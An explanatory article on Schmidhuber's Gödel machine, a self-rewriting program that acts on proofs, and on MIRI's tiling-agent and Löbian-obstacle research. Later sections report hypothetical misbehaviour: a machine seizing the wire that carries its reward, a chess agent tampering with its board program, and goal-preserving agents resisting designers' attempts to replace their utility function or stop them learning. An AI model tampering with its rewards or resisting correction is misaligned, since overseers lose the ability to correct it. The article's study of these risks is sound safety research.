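# Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and MIRI's work on proof-based self-modification

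## What the Gödel machine is and how it rewrites itself

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite serves its goal better than continuing unchanged. Its goal is to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that the language of arithmetic can express statements about its own formulas and proofs. A program that proves theorems about its own code uses the same technique. Schmidhuber and MIRI both worked on proof-based self-modification, but with different aims.

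Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, wanted an optimal general problem solver. This software would be able to start from any mediocre method, take on any formally stated task, and make the best possible use of limited hardware and time. He published the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and restated it in a journal article, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009). In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for Serious Science, he presented it as a formal version of the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves into superintelligence.

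The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) became interested in such agents because it was worried about AI goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's own account, the original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over its first three years, Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such an AI with human values was a separate problem, and the institute moved most of its research to alignment. An AI that can rewrite its code can also rewrite its goals, and an error in one rewrite may pass into every later one. SIAI wanted goals to survive any number of rewrites, and an agent that changes itself only on proof seemed a good starting point, whether or not anyone could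 make it run fast.

### Proof, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm can always decide whether a given list is a proof. Finding a proof is much harder, and a Gödel machine spends most of its computation on that search.

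A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so a Gödel machine with inconsistent axioms could prove that any rewrite is useful, even a disastrous one. A sound system proves only true statements, which is a stronger property than consistency.

A consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), though a different system may well be able to prove it. The theorem also provides an easy example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. If S is a consistent theory of this kind, it cannot refute the statement "S is inconsistent", so adding that statement to S as an axiom produces no contradiction. But the axiom is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound.

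A Gödel machine reasons about programs, running times and probabilities, which takes far more arithmetic than Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires. Its designers therefore have to assume that its axioms are consistent, because the machine cannot prove this from the axioms themselves.

### The initial software and its axioms

The machine runs in discrete cycles from 1 to T, where T need not be known in advance. In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation, which changes the machine's state s, a string of bits that covers memory, registers and everything else inside the machine. The initial software, p(1), has two parts, a problem solver that Schmidhuber labels e and a proof searcher. The problem solver reads inputs from the environment and writes outputs, and it can use any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks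 for proofs that a rewrite is useful. The software gives a fixed fraction of the cycles to e and the rest to the proof searcher, so a robot under its control acts from the start, though perhaps poorly, while the search continues.

The utility function can be anything that the designers can formalise. The typical choice is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

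Here Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward received at cycle τ, and E is the expected value given what the axioms assume about the environment. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, has to find hidden fuel depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts. Its lifetime T depends partly on its own actions, so actions that prolong its life score higher under the formula. Proof search uses up cycles of that same lifetime, so a rewrite is worth less the longer it takes to find or install. Designers can substitute other objectives, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

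To prove anything about its future utility, the machine needs premises. Schmidhuber sorts them into six kinds.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each part of the state changes from one cycle to the next | The instruction pointer goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Reward | The cost of each instruction and output, and the value of inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
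| Environment | Limits on how inputs can depend on earlier outputs | An unknown but computable probability distribution generates the inputs |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics, operations on bit strings | The standard axioms of probability theory |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at cycle 1, the software included | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
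| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u |

Most of the designers' guesses are in the environment axioms. These can be very weak, as in the table, or strong enough to describe a completely predictable world. Stronger assumptions allow shorter proofs but lead to worse mistakes if they are wrong.

The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program, so the software doesn't need to hold a full copy of itself, which would need to hold another copy, and so on. An English instruction can do the same: *Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys it writes out exactly the same instruction. It contains a recipe for its own text, and the recipe is shorter than the text. Similarly,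 the machine can store its axioms as a procedure that generates the n-th axiom on request and can work out any bit of p(1). The machine doesn't always need the complete description, because many useful theorems about its behaviour follow from a partial one.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The proof searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. A short program with a loop can write a very long proof, and a search through short programs finds that proof much sooner than a search through all proofs in order of length, which takes time exponential in the proof's length.

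Proof techniques work on three variables. One, *proof*, holds the list of theorems derived so far. Another, *switchprog*, holds a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. The last, *switchbit*, is a single bit that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 begins an unstoppable handover of control to *switchprog*. Six instructions act on these variables:

- *get-axiom(n)* appends the n-th axiom to the proof.
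- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the k-th inference rule to theorems m and n and appends the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops there.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a theorem to free memory.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies a stretch of the technique's working memory into *switchprog*.
- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the machine's current state and appends the reading as a theorem with a time stamp, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555".
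- *check()* tests whether the proof is good enough to act on, and if so acts.

No other instruction can write to *proof*, so an invalid step never gets in and verification takes almost no computation. Only *state2theorem* turns observations into theorems. It lets the machine use what it has learned from its inputs and determine a program's output by running it, which is sometimes the quickest way. It does not read bits that would change during the reading, and it relies on the memory working properly. Schmidhuber concedes that physical hardware makes errors, and that a realistic version would have to use theorems that hold only with some probability.

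What *check()* looks for is a target theorem, a statement about a particular cycle t₁ in the near future:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The sign ⊕ means "the same state, except that this bit has this value". The left side is the expected utility if the machine hands control to *switchprog* at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if it keeps its current software and continues searching. The right side accounts for any better rewrites the search might still find, which is why Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes the test globally optimal.

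When a proof technique calls *check()*, the routine first looks at the last theorem in *proof*. If that theorem does not have the form of a target theorem, *check()* does nothing. Otherwise, it determines whether enough time remains to set *switchbit* before the clock reaches t₁. Suppose that t₁ is cycle 1,500. A proof completed by cycle 1,000 leaves plenty of time, but one completed at cycle 1,499 is probably useless because the theorem compares the two options only at t₁, so *check()* exits. If there is enough time, *check()* sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to *switchprog*. The machine can set *switchbit* to 1 or transfer control to *switchprog* only in this way. After that, *switchprog* may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher and *check()* itself, except what is reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input variable.

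A proof technique might reach a target theorem in two steps. It first predicts facts about t₁, such as that the software will still be p(1) and that *switchprog* will hold a certain string of bits. It then proves that, given those facts, switching has the higher utility. An ordinary rule of inference combines the two results to give the theorem. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, because it only has to prove which is larger. For example, it may be enough to prove that one subroutine of the proof searcher can run twice as fast and that installing the faster version takes a negligible part of T.

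Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. Under that rule, the machine changes itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

A rewrite can be small. The machine might shift cycles between the proof searcher and e, or change e so that it runs experiments on its surroundings. Schmidhuber expects limited changes to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later. A rewrite can also be large. A machine with a hard problem and a hundred years to live might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

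### The initial search

The machine cannot rewrite itself until it finds a first target theorem, and it must find that theorem with its initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber allows any searcher but describes one in detail, adapted from a method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It assigns a probability P(w) to every proof technique w. A simple choice is to halve the probability with each extra bit of program, so that a technique n bits long gets 2^-n. In phase i, the search runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2^-i for at most 2^i·P(w) steps, wiping the working memory after each one. Each new phase doubles the step limits and restarts every technique from the beginning.

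Four techniques with the binary codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 are enough to show how this divides the time.

| Phase | 0 (P = 1/2) | 10 (P = 1/4) | 110 (P = 1/8) | 111 (P = 1/8) | Steps in the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

Suppose technique 110 is the one that works and it needs four steps to write its proof. It gets them in phase 5. By the end of that phase, the search has run 60 steps, 15 times as many as the proof needed.

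The same arithmetic gives a general bound. No code is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1 and phase i takes at most 2^i steps. A technique with code w that needs f steps finishes in the first phase where 2^i is at least f/P(w). By the end of that phase, the search has used fewer than 4f/P(w) steps, not counting the time for wiping memory. If the technique needs f(k) steps on a task of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k). This constant is proportional to 1/P(w) and does not grow with k. The search is therefore asymptotically optimal, meaning that its running time grows no faster than that of the best technique as tasks get harder.

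That constant hides the time lost because the searcher doesn't know which technique to run. For a technique 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, 1/P(w) is 2^100, or roughly 10^30. At a billion steps a second, the search might take about 40 trillion years to reach that technique's first step. Schmidhuber states that the result assumes a lifetime long enough to absorb the constant. Designers can shrink it by choosing a programming language in which useful techniques are short, by giving likely techniques a higher P(w), or by adding theorems about the searcher to the axioms so that the machine need not prove them. After a first success, the searcher can also keep the technique that worked and spend half its time on programs that begin with it. Rewriting the searcher can remove the overhead only for later searches, because the original searcher must find the proof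 that justifies the first rewrite.

### A fixed proof searcher, and improvements without proofs

The closest relative of the Gödel machine is Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a bounded version of his AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses actions by their expected reward across all computable environments, which would take unlimited computing power. AIXI(t,l) considers only programs of length at most l that use at most t steps per cycle. Before it acts, it goes through every proof up to some maximum length L. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never predicts more reward for itself than it can expect. Then, in every cycle, it runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action recommended by the one that predicts the highest reward. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a setup time on the order of L²·2^L steps and a time per cycle on the order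 of t·2^l.

AIXI(t,l) and the Gödel machine both select programs by proof, but only the Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher. AIXI(t,l) must also complete its full setup whatever the task. Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with a Gödel machine whose initial problem solver e is AIXI(t,l), in a world where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof establishes that the machine should abandon the long, unrewarded setup and start pressing. AIXI(t,l) on its own would complete the setup first. The example favors the Gödel machine, since Schmidhuber picks both the world and the axioms so that the proof is short. When the first useful proof is long and no short technique produces it, the Gödel machine also has an enormous constant overhead.

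There are also improvements the machine will never make. Any consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and "this rewrite raises expected utility" may be one of them. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves a target theorem. With limited resources, it also misses improvements whose proofs exist but require more memory or time than it has.

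How much this limits the machine in practice is open to argument. In the 2009 paper, Schmidhuber discusses Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that the program computes has a given non-trivial property. On an extreme reading, the machine could prove only trivial improvements. He replies that Rice's theorem deals with functions over infinite domains, whereas a machine with a finite life meets a finite number of events. That is a fair reply, but a finite question can still have a proof too long to find. He adds that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This is harder to accept, because people often adopt better methods on the basis of trials. So did Schmidhuber's own earlier learning systems, which kept a self-modification if the measured rate of reward had risen since they made it and undid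 it otherwise. A Gödel machine can run trials too, and *state2theorem* will record the results, but the machine keeps running its original problem solver until it can use those results, together with its axioms, to prove that a rewrite is useful.

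## What the proofs guarantee about optimality and goals

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the designers can write the utility function u as a formula and that the machine's formal system is consistent. Under these assumptions, Schmidhuber concludes that once the machine has proved a target theorem, starting the present *switchprog* to carry out the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

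### Why a proved switch beats waiting

A target theorem mentions only one *switchprog*, but its right side includes the value of any later rewrites that the search might find. If a better rewrite were coming soon enough to be worth the wait, the right side would be larger and the theorem would be false. Schmidhuber's proof relies on this to show that the machine does not get stuck at a local optimum.

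The left side likewise covers everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber uses this to answer people who ask what stops a later self-change from being destructive. The machine makes the first change only after proving that it is useful with all the later changes counted. However, the proof concerns an expected total, so a rewrite with a small chance of wrecking the machine later can still pass if its gains outweigh that risk.

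Some invented numbers show how the comparison works in Schmidhuber's lever-pressing world. Suppose a machine lives for T = 1,000 steps and can earn at most 1 unit of reward a step. Its initial solver needs 400 unrewarded set-up steps and then earns 1 a step. Installing any other program takes 10 unrewarded steps. At step 100, the searcher completes a proof about a *switchprog* that presses a lever that yields 1 a step.

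| Choice at step 100 | Rewarded steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the lever now | 111 to 1,000 | 890 |
| Switch to something else later | 112 to 1,000 at best | At most 889 |
| Never switch | 401 to 1,000 | 600 |

Given the cap on reward and the installation time, no program the searcher might find next could bring the total above 889, so the proof does not require predicting which one that would be.

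The proof is much harder if the axioms set a looser cap, such as 2 units a step, while the lever still yields 1. The cap then doesn't rule out finding a program one step later that earns 1,778, so the machine can no longer justify the switch in this way. It must also prove that the searcher will not find such a program soon enough, which requires analysing the searcher's future run. If it never finds that proof, it completes the set-up and earns 600, which is 290 less than the lever would have yielded.

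No general procedure removes this difficulty. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modification is an improvement. They also construct a self-improving program that simulates its own source code, and show that it makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee therefore applies to their program, but it still depends on proofs that may not exist.

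### Better than the current program, or best

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff questioned the guarantee in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, whose decision rule approves successors with nearly the same design and goals. They discuss meliorizing, the policy of switching to a new program whenever the agent can prove it better than the current one. A program can be better than the current one without being the best available. In their example, an asteroid is approaching and the agent finds a program that would save 1,000 people. It switches to that program, which improves no further, even if more searching would have found a way to save everyone.

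The reply from Schmidhuber's theorem is that if continued search would find the better plan in time, not switching has the higher utility, and the agent can prove otherwise only if its axioms are faulty. An agent can make the mistake in the example if it compares the new program only with its current behaviour, but a Gödel machine must also count everything the searcher would later contribute.

This reply makes the optimum depend on the searcher. If a plan to save everyone exists but the searcher would not reach it before the impact, saving 1,000 people and stopping may count as globally optimal. Schmidhuber accepts this, describing the chosen rewrite as the best relative to the machine's resource limits and its initial proof search strategy. "Globally optimal" is a generous term here, since a different searcher might have saved everyone.

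The machine must also prove an upper limit on the value of suggestions it has not yet seen. With a week left, it may be unable to rule out finding a much better plan, so it would not act until it could prove that there was no time to find one, perhaps with only a minute left. A smaller rewrite could avoid this delay by beginning the rescue and leaving the searcher running, so that the machine does not give up later improvements. But to value those improvements properly, the machine would have to prove that the rewrites it accepts later will be good ones, and proof-based agents have trouble trusting their own later proofs. This trouble makes the machine more likely to do nothing. It doesn't justify the asteroid swap, because failing to prove that waiting is valuable doesn't prove that waiting is worthless.

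### Consistent axioms and true axioms

Schmidhuber's proof assumes only that the formal system is consistent. This is enough to guarantee that some kinds of theorems are true. For example, running a program for 1,000 steps settles whether it prints 1 in that time, and a theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce the run as a proof. If the theory also proved the wrong answer, it would contradict itself, so a consistent theory of this kind is right about every claim that a finite computation can settle. It is also right whenever it proves that a program will never print 1, because if the program did print 1, the theory could prove that too.

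A consistent theory can, however, prove false claims that something will eventually happen. The consistent but unsound theory from the earlier example, which adds the axiom "S is inconsistent" to a consistent S, proves that a program searching for a contradiction in S will find one, although it never will. Suppose a machine reasons in this theory, its axioms set no limit on its lifetime, and it would receive an enormous reward when the search succeeds. It could prove that it should abandon everything else and search. To rule out such errors, the designers need a sound theory.

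A fixed lifetime removes some of this problem. If T is 1,000 and the environment is a known deterministic program, the total reward is the result of a finite computation, and consistency is enough. But Schmidhuber also allows an unknown T and an environment that the machine knows only through its axioms, and logic can't guarantee that those axioms are true of the world. Suppose the lever in the example jams after step 200. The proof at step 100 is still valid and the axioms may be consistent, but the machine switches and earns 90 instead of the 600 its initial solver would have earned.

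A false axiom can also destroy consistency. Suppose the axioms state that the lever pays on every press. The machine presses it once and gets no payment, and *state2theorem* records this as a theorem. The system now contains a contradiction, so it can prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities. If the axioms give a payment a 99.8% chance, a missed payment doesn't contradict them. But the observations wouldn't contradict a badly wrong probability either, so the machine may go on using it.

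Another safeguard is to use a logic in which a contradiction does not prove everything. In the mailing-list thread *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered this property desirable in an advanced AI for safety reasons. Such a logic would stop one faulty reading from making every rewrite provable, but it would not correct the faulty axiom.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knew how to prove the theorems that the machine needs. Proving that a shortcut always gives the same answer as the full calculation is a familiar task. He regarded proving that a shortcut will probably help, and by enough to raise expected utility, as a new class of problem. In an earlier message, he imagined a machine whose program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. A rewrite that doubled the program's speed would also double the rate of shocks. The machine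 therefore needs a premise that the program does something useful before it can prove that a faster version is an improvement.

Schmidhuber answers general doubts about proof in an uncertain world by arguing that designers can give the machine the standard axioms of probability, and that researchers already prove many theorems about learning methods in random environments. The existing theorems show that such proofs are possible, but they offer less reassurance about shortcuts the machine improvises, because nobody has worked out the theory for those in advance.

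Yudkowsky still saw an advantage in proof for an AI that rewrites itself many times. If it makes a million rewrites, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. In a 2013 post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he pointed out that proofs carry no significant independent risk of failure at each step if their axioms are "semantically true". All the proofs depend on the same axioms, so the risk does not build up with the number of rewrites. But if an axiom is false, many rewrites may go wrong together.

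### Keeping a goal

The utility function is part of the software, so a Gödel machine can rewrite it. Schmidhuber allows this only when the machine proves that the new function is better according to the old one. In his example, the machine would not adopt a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards in the near future, because both sides of the target theorem use the present function. Those rewards are worth nothing under the present function, and a successor that pursued them would neglect what that function rewards. Similarly, someone who objects to killing would refuse a pill that creates a desire to kill.

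Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar result for agents that maximise expected utility but do not search for proofs. An agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value will not choose to change its utility function. Schmidhuber's rule allows more changes. A machine might replace its utility function with an equivalent formula that is faster to compute, or might even accept a different goal if somebody offered it enough reward, judged by its current utility function.

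SIAI wanted this kind of stability, but it also wanted a way to correct mistakes. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that the AI would understand its own goal system and could change it in any way. A programmer's correction would then last through rounds of self-improvement only if the AI's own beliefs about its goals reflected that correction. He thought programmer error was nearly certain, so he wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' mistakes about what is good. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would act well even if every programmer had the wrong idea of Friendly action. The Gödel machine has no such mechanism. Its utility function u is correct by definition, and the machine makes a correction only if doing so scores higher under u.

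In the 2004 discussion, Wei Dai, another participant, wrote that the axioms might contain errors that the AI could not fix, such as a carelessly defined utility function, and that he did not see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was the entire problem of Friendly AI "in a nutshell". He added that it was hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for leaving the problem open unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine.

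MIRI later kept the proof requirement but changed what the agent has to prove. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that approve a self-modification only after proving that it is, in a certain sense, safe. They called this architecture very similar to Schmidhuber's. They expected an advanced AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its design intact, so they wanted an agent that could at least justify minor changes.

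### Keeping the wrong goal

Keeping a utility function stable does little good if the goal is poor, as one of Schmidhuber's own examples shows. Suppose a task rewards the machine for repeating one action that stimulates a "pleasure center", as fast as possible and forever. The machine may prove that it should delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because thinking takes time that it could spend on the action. This rewrite is optimal and preserves the utility function, but it removes the machine's intelligence, so the machine could no longer work out whether its designers had wanted something else.

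Schmidhuber regards such environments as uninteresting, but a capable machine might turn an interesting environment into one. The designers may intend the two input bits in his sample reward axiom to signal good work, but the axiom describes only the bits. A machine that can reach the wire carrying them may be able to prove that it should take control of the wire.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the ability to self-modify is harmless. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. The agent can make any such modification at any time, so the model overstates what a real agent could do. The paper compares three agents that evaluate the future differently.

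| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future; the result is the same | Adopts a function that gives every outcome the top score |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only modifications that are harmless by its present function |

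Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it send a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent sends the command because every later position will then earn the maximum utility. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would be satisfied with any move and would win fewer games. Since it currently values winning, it doesn't send the command.

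Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the agent's original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. The proof holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options. This matters for Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which lets a Gödel machine make changes that bring no gain. Hibbard's result covers only agents that require a strict gain.

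The paper gives the Gödel machine as an example of a self-modifying agent, and the machine's target theorem has the realistic form because it applies the present utility function and takes account of what the new program will do. But the result also requires that the agent know how each action would modify it, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its past modifications. A Gödel machine has to derive the effects of a rewrite from its axioms, so its safety depends on how accurate those axioms are. Schmidhuber's utility function u can also depend on the machine's whole internal state, so the designers would have to ensure that u doesn't depend on past rewrites.

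The theorem also does not cover interference with the agent's inputs. The realistic chess player will not change its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program so that it receives the reward for winning without winning. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, surveyed the literature on this kind of problem in 2013 and concluded that it was still unsolved for machines above a certain capacity. He disagreed with the many authors who expected rational self-improving machines not to tamper with their rewards.

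Everitt and colleagues also describe harmful effects of goal preservation. If the initial utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to replace that function. If the designers intend the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. If exploring lowers the utility it expects, the agent may also remove the routine that makes it explore, and so keep false beliefs about the world.

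## Why the machine struggles to approve a successor like itself

When a Gödel machine rewrites its proof searcher, it hands control to a program that will make further rewrites based on its own proofs. Before switching, the machine must prove that this will turn out well. If the machine and its successor reason in the same theory, Löb's theorem rules out the obvious argument, which is that the successor acts only on what it has proved and that whatever it proves is true.

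### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. Gödel had studied a statement that asserts its own unprovability, and the logician Leon Henkin had asked about statements that assert their own provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts that Löb answered with a limit on what a consistent system can prove about its own soundness. Let S be a theory that contains basic arithmetic, and write □P for "S proves P". If S proves □P → P ("if P is provable in S, then P is true"), then S proves P.

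The proof resembles a trick with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

A consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own statements, so the trick fails there. But it can define provability, and Gödel's technique yields a statement L that S proves equivalent to "□L → P". The proof also needs three standard facts:

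- (a) If S proves X, then S proves □X.
- (b) S proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
- (c) S proves □X → □□X.

Now assume that S proves □P → P.

1. S proves L → (□L → P), because of how L is built.
2. S proves □L → □(□L → P), by (a) and (b).
3. S proves □L → (□□L → □P), by (b).
4. S proves □L → □□L, by (c).
5. S proves □L → □P, from steps 3 and 4.
6. S proves □L → P, from step 5 and the assumption.
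7. S proves L, because L is equivalent to the statement in step 6.
8. S proves □L, by (a).
9. S proves P, from steps 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at step 6. If P is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to S proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that S proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case.

If S is sound, every statement of the form □P → P is true, and a person who believes in S will believe them all. But by the theorem, S can prove such a statement only when it can prove P itself.

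### Parent and offspring

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered this limit in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, so called because the design repeats from parent to offspring like a pattern of tiles. They consider a parent, A1, that might build an offspring, A0. Both reason in S, and each takes an action only after proving it safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters.

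A1 can read A0's code and confirm that A0 never acts without a valid proof. A1 can therefore prove:

*For every action b, if A0 takes b, then S proves "b is safe".*

To approve A0, it needs something slightly different:

*For every action b, if A0 takes b, then b is safe.*

The missing step is "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it proves that every b is safe, which a sound theory does not do because some actions would be ruinous. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A1 has no particular reason to suspect A0, which may be an exact copy of it, but A1 cannot rule out that S is inconsistent. If S is inconsistent, A0 could prove that any action achieves the goal, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out.

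The difficulty arises largely because the original AI must trust every proof its successor might produce. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a LessWrong post, observed that the original AI can check any given proof from its modified self, but has to approve the modification before those proofs exist. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) draws the same distinction between accepting one judgement by a second agent and vouching for any judgement that agent might make. If A1 could predict A0's exact action, it could try to prove that action safe directly. But A1 usually builds A0 because A0 may find actions A1 has not thought of.

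*A simple model of the loebstacle* quantifies this difficulty with a chain of agents that take turns. Each can quit, explode or continue. Quitting yields 0 and exploding yields −10. Continuing yields 1 for the first agent, 1/2 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on, plus whatever the next agent's choice yields. If everyone continues, the first agent's total is 2. Each agent goes through claims of the form "this action yields at least u", from the highest u to the lowest, and takes the action in the first claim that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, proves.

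Suppose the second agent's list begins with a claim that exploding yields at least 1. The claim is false, so the agent will pass over it if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the agent will find a proof of the claim and explode. The first agent cannot prove that this won't happen, so it cannot prove that continuing yields more than −9. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits and gives up a total of 2, even though the second agent would not have exploded.

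### A faster proof searcher

The same difficulty affects one of the mildest rewrites a Gödel machine could make. Suppose its current searcher will examine 1,000 more proofs before time runs out, and a new one with the same axioms and rules would examine 2,000. A person would see that the new searcher is better, since it can find everything the old one can and more.

That judgement assumes the additional proofs will do no harm. The faster machine will carry out any rewrite for which one of them establishes a target theorem, so the present machine must prove that such a rewrite is useful. It could examine the additional 1,000 proofs itself, but then it would be doing the faster searcher's work. A general argument would need the premise that whatever S proves about a rewrite is true, which S cannot prove. If the machine could prove directly that a particular later rewrite was useful, it could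 make that rewrite now and skip the search.

The machine also has trouble predicting what the new searcher will do. Whether the searcher reaches its 1,500th proof depends on whether an earlier proof has caused it to rewrite itself, so the machine has to reason about a long series of possible rewrites before it can compare the two searchers.

A Gödel machine might still replace its original proof searcher, but it cannot turn the usual reason for wanting a faster one into a proof.

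### The Gödel machine as a suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares made the problem more exact with a simplified design, the suggester-verifier agent. The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, and a suggester, a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. After an observation o, the suggester may offer an action a together with a proof in S of this target theorem, where EU stands for expected utility:

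EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy, which can be as cautious as "do nothing". Anyone who believes that S proves only truths can conclude that the agent will do at least as well as its fallback.

An action can include installing a new program, so the agent can consider a successor of the same kind, with its own suggester and fallback policy. To approve it, the agent has to prove that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own, and that the successor will do at least as well as that fallback. The agent's designers accepted the second claim when they chose the architecture because they relied on the soundness of S. If the successor also uses S, the agent cannot rely on its soundness in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares explain that if it could, Löb's theorem would imply that S also proves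 every possible action to be at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst of all possible policies.

They then recast the Gödel machine in these terms. Its fallback is to continue unchanged, which they treat as rewriting itself into an identical Gödel machine with the same fallback. This exposes the machine to the Löbian obstacle whenever it tries to switch to another Gödel machine that uses the same theory.

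The machine also has trouble approving a new program that contains no proof searcher. Schmidhuber's target theorem requires switching to be strictly better than staying, and staying means keeping a searcher that may approve other programs later. If S is inconsistent, that searcher might approve anything, including, by luck, the best policy available. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that switching is better.

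A small change to the earlier lever example is enough to create this difficulty. The lifetime, set-up time and installation time are unchanged, but the lever now gives a reward of only 0.7 a step. The axioms leave open whether some other program would get 1 a step without the long set-up, and no valid proof identifies such a program.

| Course from step 100 | Rewarded steps | Reward per step | Total |
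|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the lever | 111 to 1,000 | 0.7 | 623 |
| Stay, and the searcher approves nothing | 401 to 1,000 | 1 | 600 |
| Stay, and at step 101 the searcher approves a program that earns 1 | 112 to 1,000 | 1 | 889 |

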